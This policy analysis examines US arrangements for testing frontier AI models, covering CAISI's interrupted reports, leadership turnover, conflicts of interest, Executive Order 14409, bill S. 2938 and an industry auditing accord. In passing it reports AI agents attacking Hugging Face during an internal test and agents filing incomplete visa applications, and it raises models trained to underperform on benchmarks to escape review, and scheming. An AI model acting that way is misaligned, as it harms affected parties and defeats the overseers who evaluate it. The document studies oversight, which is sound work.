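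The sponsor does not seem to have dictated CAISI's results, since some of them weaken the case for a comfortable American lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found this Chinese model about level with GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, and level in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. NIST adds that GLM-5.2 looked harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models.

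Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 to ask why the centre had stopped examining propaganda in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) cites press reports that the centre's latest evaluations of those models left out content manipulation, which the Action Plan had told it to study. The centre may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, or its small staff may have thought hacking more urgent, but Khanna has no evidence for either explanation.

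### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models for cyber risk. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI.

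A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented the order. The same people said that White House officials had made the centre take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times).

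The stated reason was security, which is a good reason for some results. A detailed account of how an unreleased model broke into a network could help an attacker. The reason is much weaker for results about a Chinese model that attackers can already download.

Some officials instead saw a struggle for control. They thought Cairncross wanted more say over evaluation, and that the order had given a new group the job CAISSI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together". OpenAI was lobbying to protect the centre and increase its funding, which suggests it did not want the reports stopped. Its motives may have been mixed, since companies also feared that security officials would be slower to let them release models.

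The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican, Budd (2026), whose *CAISI Letter* asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He noted that under the order the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. His argument for openness also favoured a particular subject, since his main example of the centre's value was its reports on the flaws in Chinese models.

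The centre continued to publish some work after the order. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, about six weeks later, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within days. The centre issued its incident practices in the autumn. The Associated Press's report on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping for the whole period since June, although it may accurately describe the model assessments since July.

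Dates alone can't settle the matter either. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* records that the centre tested that model in November 2025, and the centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared the following May. The silence after Kimi K3 had lasted three and a half months when the Associated Press wrote, which is not obviously unusual for an office this small. The claim that somebody imposed the silence rests on the unnamed officials' accounts. To confirm it, Congress would need to know how many finished reports the centre is holding and who told it to hold them.

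### Who the testers answer to

The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI's ties to the White House had become closer. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, but pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

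Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that access to the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and money. That hope is reasonable, because the centre has lacked influence more than anything else. Transformer reports that the centre tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government took the model offline, and that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

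No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has altered a result. The informality is still a problem, because a formal reporting line lets a committee ask for the instruction and the name of the person who gave it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects more broadly that treating model safety as a national-security matter brings secrecy and pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

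Cairncross lost his job in November. Trump thought he lacked the credentials for it, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which also mentions his clashes with colleagues and technology companies over AI oversight. His departure is a rough test of the two explanations for the halt. If he was mainly protecting his own authority, the reports on models should soon resume. If officials regard secrecy as the right policy, little will change, particularly because the new acting cyber director, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*).

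Congress may get some answers in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to coordinate with it on them, according to a notice in Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech*. If the directive covers the contractors that run the national laboratories, the White House would learn of a committee's questions about AI tests before the committee received answers.

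### Hiring and removing people

CAISSI's staff nearly lost their jobs in February 2025, when the administration dismissed probationary employees across the government. Most of the institute's people were on probation because they had been hired recently. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing for American competitiveness. By March the office had avoided the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits objections from Congress, the staff's expertise and support from the technology industry, including companies the institute tests.

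In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director and lost the post four days later. Accounts differ on whether the White House fired him or asked him to resign. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave the centre altogether, but a correction withdrew that statement.

Many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and that looks likelier than a concern about conflicts of interest. A director should not judge the models of a company he has just left, especially if he still owns shares in it. But officials knew where Burns had worked when they appointed him, and such a concern would normally surface before an appointment. They could also have kept him away from decisions about Anthropic.

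His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman has run the centre since July while also directing NIST.

This turnover can matter even if nobody distorts a test. An acting head with a large agency to manage is in a weak position to argue with the White House about a report, and a good researcher may prefer a company's offer to a job at an office that has lost two directors in a year.

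### Testers who are also customers

Los Alamos works with OpenAI, the NNSA works with Anthropic, and several laboratories buy machines from companies that sell chips to the whole AI industry. Any of these laboratories or the NNSA may have to report that a partner's product is dangerous.

CAISI's permanent staff are federal employees, and a criminal law bars them from official work on matters in which they have a financial interest. Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so the laboratories' contracts set their conflict-of-interest rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, requires an FFRDC to be objective, independent, and free of organizational conflicts of interest. Federal law also requires agencies that sign CRADAs to have standards of conduct that cover the conflicts these agreements are likely to create.

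These rules are well suited to a scientist who owns shares in OpenAI, or to a contractor that also sells AI. They are much less clear about a laboratory that needs OpenAI's next model for its own research. One team at Los Alamos might find that the model gives useful help with a weapon while a hundred colleagues are waiting for early access to it. Nobody on the team would profit from playing down the result, but everyone would know that the laboratory could lose that access.

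There is no public case of a laboratory understating the danger of a company's AI product. The one visible lapse at Los Alamos, an overstated announcement about AI and novices, made OpenAI's product look more dangerous and the laboratory's work look more important. A laboratory that wants funds to study a threat has a reason to find one, and this may matter as much as its ties to companies.

xAI's case involved more direct power over a tester. The company signed a testing agreement with the US institute while Musk was leading the cost-cutting campaign, known as DOGE, that threatened the institute's staff. He could therefore have harmed the office that was to examine his own company's models. Axios found no sign that the agreement had bought the institute's survival, and the other reasons for its escape are sufficient. But an evaluator in that position would find it hard to convince anybody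 that a favourable report on xAI was honest.

The government can also rewrite the terms of access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026, new versions reflecting Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 agreements. A routine update after a change of government could explain this. Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether the new terms affect which dangers the centre may test for.

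### Companies and charities

Companies do much of the published research on AI safety, and counting their papers by topic gives some idea of what they neglect. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none in three areas: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They also judged that the companies would not have much more reason to study these areas later.

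The second gap looks important after the Hugging Face attack. But the count may miss research that companies keep private, and companies have published more on misaligned models since 2024. A missing subject also does not prove that commercial interest kept it out, because a new field has gaps for many reasons.

Companies can also shape the evidence by deciding what outsiders see, as OpenAI did with METR's investigation. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now promote checks by independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or do without them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role is left for government testing if companies choose their own examiners.

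Charities did more than either companies or governments to create the study of existential risk. The largest, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It employed Carlsmith and was a partner in the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. Its interests are partly tied to the AI industry's, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

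Such a funder can build a field without asking anyone to change an opinion, just as a navy can by paying only for microwave research. An official who later consults "the experts" on extinction will hear from people the funder paid and from their students, and the size of that group will partly reflect one couple's choice of cause.

The same charity has paid for work that challenged that cause, including the superforecasters' responses to Carlsmith. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown centre that has warned NIST against reading too much into a model's dangerous-looking outputs. The charge that it buys conclusions is therefore weak. Critics have a much stronger case that it decided which question a generation of researchers would study, though its defenders can answer that nobody else was paying for that work at the time.

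Public money fills some of these gaps. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme funds systems with safety built in, an area where the three companies had done little work. UK AISI ran tests on the live internet to look for behaviour that a developer would prefer not to publicise. But public programmes also take private money. The Alignment Project, for example, received funding from OpenAI.

Governments also distort evaluation in ways that companies and charities cannot. They can classify a result, where a company can only withhold it, and they can tell a whole civil service which words to use. In little more than a year, the American government has told its testers to study a rival's models, interrupted their reports and removed a director within a week of appointing him.

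The best protection against steering so far has come from having sponsors with different interests. CAISSI kept most of its findings on American models private, while UK AISI published scores for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. British ministers had no obvious reason to flatter or embarrass either developer. But the two governments are not fully independent of each other if both rely on the same few companies for access. Britain reportedly risked losing that access in September 2026.

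## Who should test advanced AI

An evaluation involves five jobs: setting the standard, running the test, receiving the result, deciding what happens to the release, and paying. The more of these jobs a sponsor controls, the more easily it can steer the evaluation. The United States has not settled who should do them for the most advanced models. An executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies are in force, and several other designs exist as bills or proposals.

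### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order's testing provisions cover only hacking ability. They require agencies to build classified cyber benchmarks and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and helps protect the government's own, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

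Developers choose whether to take part, and the White House text rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. A developer whose model is above the threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that federal officials help choose and that get the model early to help strengthen their defences. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week and still comply with the order.

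An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the framework was meant for big jumps in cyber ability, not for new versions of existing models.

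A thirty-day review leaves plenty of time to run some cyber tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through "Zero Energy" in just over five hours. But UK AISI had spent five months building that test, so a model with an unexpected skill could get through the whole review before anyone had a way to measure that skill. Leaving new versions of a model out of the review is also risky, since the newer version of Mythos Preview was probably a better attacker than the first.

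The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists similar gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear which organisations should do much of the technical work.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order provides no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which reports his comment, notes that the Defense Department had already labelled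 Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

### Who checks the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The executive order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA sets the standard alone. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) reads it as telling the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build the benchmark together, with the NSA's director making the final decision on each model. Even on that reading, the NSA helps write the standard it applies.

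Liu worries that no outsider with the right expertise could catch an error. If the NSA allowed too few tokens per attempt, dangerous models would score below the threshold. GPT-5.5, for example, did worse on one British hacking task until the testers lifted the token limit. Outsiders found no problem there because the British institute had published and explained the limit. If the benchmark were classified, they couldn't examine the limit.

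Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as assessors, and names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA)
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The model is FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials decide whether to authorise it. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

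FFRDCs have secure buildings and cleared staff, and the limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for funding. They are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors the IDA centre. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that told the NSA its benchmark was wrong would be criticising an agency that pays for its work.

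One remedy would be to add a laboratory with a different sponsor, such as Livermore. Livermore would not be perfectly neutral either, because the Energy Department's laboratories have ties to AI companies. But two teams that depend on different organisations are less likely to make the same convenient mistake. If the second team needed two weeks, it would use nearly half of the 30 days.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

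The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI systems to join a testing programme run by the Energy Department and to hand over material on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Releasing a system without meeting these duties would be illegal.

The bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day and no maximum. At the minimum rate, a year of defiance would cost $365 million, which a company spending billions on data centres might decide to pay.

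S. 2938 covers far more dangers than Trump's order. The department would have to report on weapons, self-replication and "scheming", in which a system tries to deceive its designers or operators. It would also help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", and prepare options for government oversight, including nationalisation. Much of this would be new to the department's laboratories, which have published no tests for loss of control.

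The bill does not fully solve the problem that Liu sees in the order. The Energy Department would write the protocols and run the tests, with independent assessments only "to the extent feasible". The department would also be evaluating companies whose models and computing time it wants for the Genesis Mission.

The bill also leaves a gap inside companies, because it defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when OpenAI had not deployed them in this sense. The duty to take part in the programme would begin earlier, since it covers people who start a training run, but the ban on release would not contain agents still in the laboratory.

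Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Congress has not enacted it. The bill will lapse unless that changes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The earlier Department of Energy AI Act, from Senators Manchin and Murkowski, lapsed in January 2025 when the Congress considering it ended. It would have authorised a large AI research programme at the department, including work on AI's risks, but would not have made testing of companies' models compulsory.

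### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

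Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that no one announced a way to enforce it. Duball also cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so the auditors may spend their first month without an agreed standard to check against. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

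Each company will hire its own auditor. Listed companies also hire their own accountants, but those accountants follow published rules and a regulator inspects their firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is still a good one because an auditor who is too critical may lose the contract to a more lenient one.

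One advantage of the accord over the order and S. 2938 is that it deals directly with models inside the companies. Its signatories promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if somebody had been watching them and had the authority to switch them off.

### A stronger CAISSI or a public project

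Strengthening CAISSI would keep standards and unclassified tests with a civilian agency that can publish its methods. Representative Obernolte's bill would not oblige anyone to follow the centre's advice. Congress could go further by requiring the centre to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation by a fixed date. Officials would then need a legal reason to withhold a report, and could not do so just by quietly instructing staff.

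Even a well-funded CAISI would need other agencies for classified work, and developers could still refuse to let it test their unreleased models. It must also promote American AI, which is hard to reconcile with publicly reporting that an American model is unsafe.

A single public AI project would remove AI companies' power to refuse testers access, because the government would build or take over the most advanced models and employ the people who test them. Testers could examine the weights, the training data and every earlier version without negotiating. They could also begin before training finished, which would help them study how models develop unwanted aims.

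If the government built advanced AI itself, the people who wanted the project to succeed would also employ the people looking for reasons to stop it. NASA was a public agency with its own safety checks, and they did not prevent the *Challenger* disaster. A public AI project would need a safety office that has a separate budget and reports to someone outside the project. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear warheads, and rival AI teams could review each other's work in a similar way. These safeguards would not bind foreign developers, and a government project might push other governments to start their own.

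The designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Sets the standard | Runs the test | Sees the result | Can stop a release | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Federal agencies, possibly with the NSA's director deciding | Federal agencies | Agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | Only the developer, under this order | Existing agency budgets |
| The order with FFRDCs, proposed | Federal agencies | FFRDCs | FFRDCs and agencies | Only the developer | The Defense Department |
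| S. 2938, a bill | The Energy Department | The department, with outside assessors where feasible | The department, the developer and Congress | The law, if the developer will not take part | The government, with no sum in the bill |
| Stronger CAISSI, proposed | CAISSI | CAISSI | The developer and agencies, and the public if CAISSI publishes | Only the developer | Congress |
| White House accord, in force | Each company | The company's staff and its auditor | The company's board committee | The company | The company |
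| Single public project, an idea | The project's safety office | The same office | The project's leaders and their political superiors | The project's leaders | The government |

### A failed test a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and power companies next Monday. This Monday, in a classified test, the model takes over a simulated power company in 8 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards do not stop it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Each attempt takes five hours, so the testers could run about 30 more before the release one after another, and many more in parallel. That would be enough to reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would be much harder to find out whether they had built the simulated network badly.

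#### Under the executive order

The order lets the NSA and the other agencies share assessments with the developer "as appropriate", so they decide how much to disclose. Hickok warns that developers' staff without clearances may not learn how their own model scored. An engineer might hear that the safeguards are too weak but not which attack got past them, which would make the safeguards hard to fix quickly.

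The developer could then delay the release, or send the model first to a few power companies that need to find the same flaws in their own networks. The agencies have some bargaining power because they help choose the partners, but the order doesn't let them stop the developer from going ahead with the release.

Officials may have other powers, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that remembers this may treat a request as an order. This could prevent a disaster, but it also lets officials stop a release without publishing the rule or the evidence, and the public might never learn that the test took place.

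#### Under S. 2938

The developer was required to take part, and Energy Department scientists may already have the model's weights on a secure computer. The scientists must give the developer a formal report that identifies the risks and any safety measures.

The developer can probably release the model on the following Monday. S. 2938 bans a release by a developer that refuses to take part in the programme or to hand over material, but it sets no pass mark and does not require the model to be safe. The department could ask for more information, and a developer that released the model without supplying it would face the daily fine. The department could also argue that a developer has not properly taken part until the tests are finished, but a court would have to decide whether that was right.

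Congress would get its first plan based on the programme's findings within 360 days of the law's enactment, and updates at least once a year. Legislators could therefore wait many months to read about the failed test.

So the model could reach the banks on Monday under either design. S. 2938 adds a guarantee that somebody tests the model, and it gives the testers better access. To turn a failed test into a ban, Congress would have to set a threshold for each danger, name an official who could make exceptions, and create a quick appeal for developers who think the government has made a mistake. Liu's proposal would help most with the appeal, since a second cleared team could examine the simulated network during the week without revealing the test.

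### Secrecy and outside checks

There is good reason to keep cyber benchmarks secret. Hickok accepts that adversaries could learn from a published benchmark which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train its model to do well on the published questions, or to do badly on them if a low score meant avoiding the review.

The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes or favouritism. Hickok complains that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and journalists could not tell whether the NSA treated two companies alike.

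Agencies can keep the dangerous details of an evaluation secret and publish much of the rest, as UK AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. They could report how many attempts a model had, whether its safeguards were on, how wide the margin of error was, and how often a second team agreed. They could publish less about nuclear weapons evaluations, so an auditor with a security clearance would have to do more of the checking. Each additional person or computer with access also increases the risk of a leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of details about advanced models could attract attackers.

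### Expertise and independence

The people who know most about a danger often work for an organisation with an interest in the test's result. Developers know their own models best, but they also want to sell them. The NSA knows how real attackers behave, but it also uses software flaws to spy, so it has reason to value a model that finds them. It is also likely to be a customer for the models it assesses, because three days after the June order, Trump directed national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

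A university team with no contracts from the government or AI companies would be more independent, but it might lack the clearances and practical experience to design a realistic attack, and its independence would be of little use if its tests were too easy.

Splitting the work avoids some of these problems. The NSA could write the attack scenarios, an FFRDC or national laboratory could run and score them, and an official outside both could decide what to do. The people with the most expertise would then have less control over the result. The arrangement would be slower and more expensive, so it makes most sense for classified tests that could stop a release. CAISSI can test an openly released model such as Kimi K3, publish the method and let other people repeat the work.

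### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. According to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, the group must assess the risks of AI and say what responsibility the federal government should have for it. No report had appeared by 4 December 2026.

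At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science and technology advisers to examine three areas. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area could lead to federal testing for loss of control again, or it could involve little more than assigning blame after an accident.

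Jay Clayton, who leads the group, has spoken mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he wants an incident reporting system and that the group is considering making reports mandatory. He cited Anthropic AI agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Mandatory reporting would help evaluators learn which failures happen in practice, but it would not settle who should test a model before release.

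Clayton also has a stake in the answer, because he will be advising the president partly on how much power his own offices should have. He leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and as acting national cyber director he is one of the people the NSA's director must consult about covered models.
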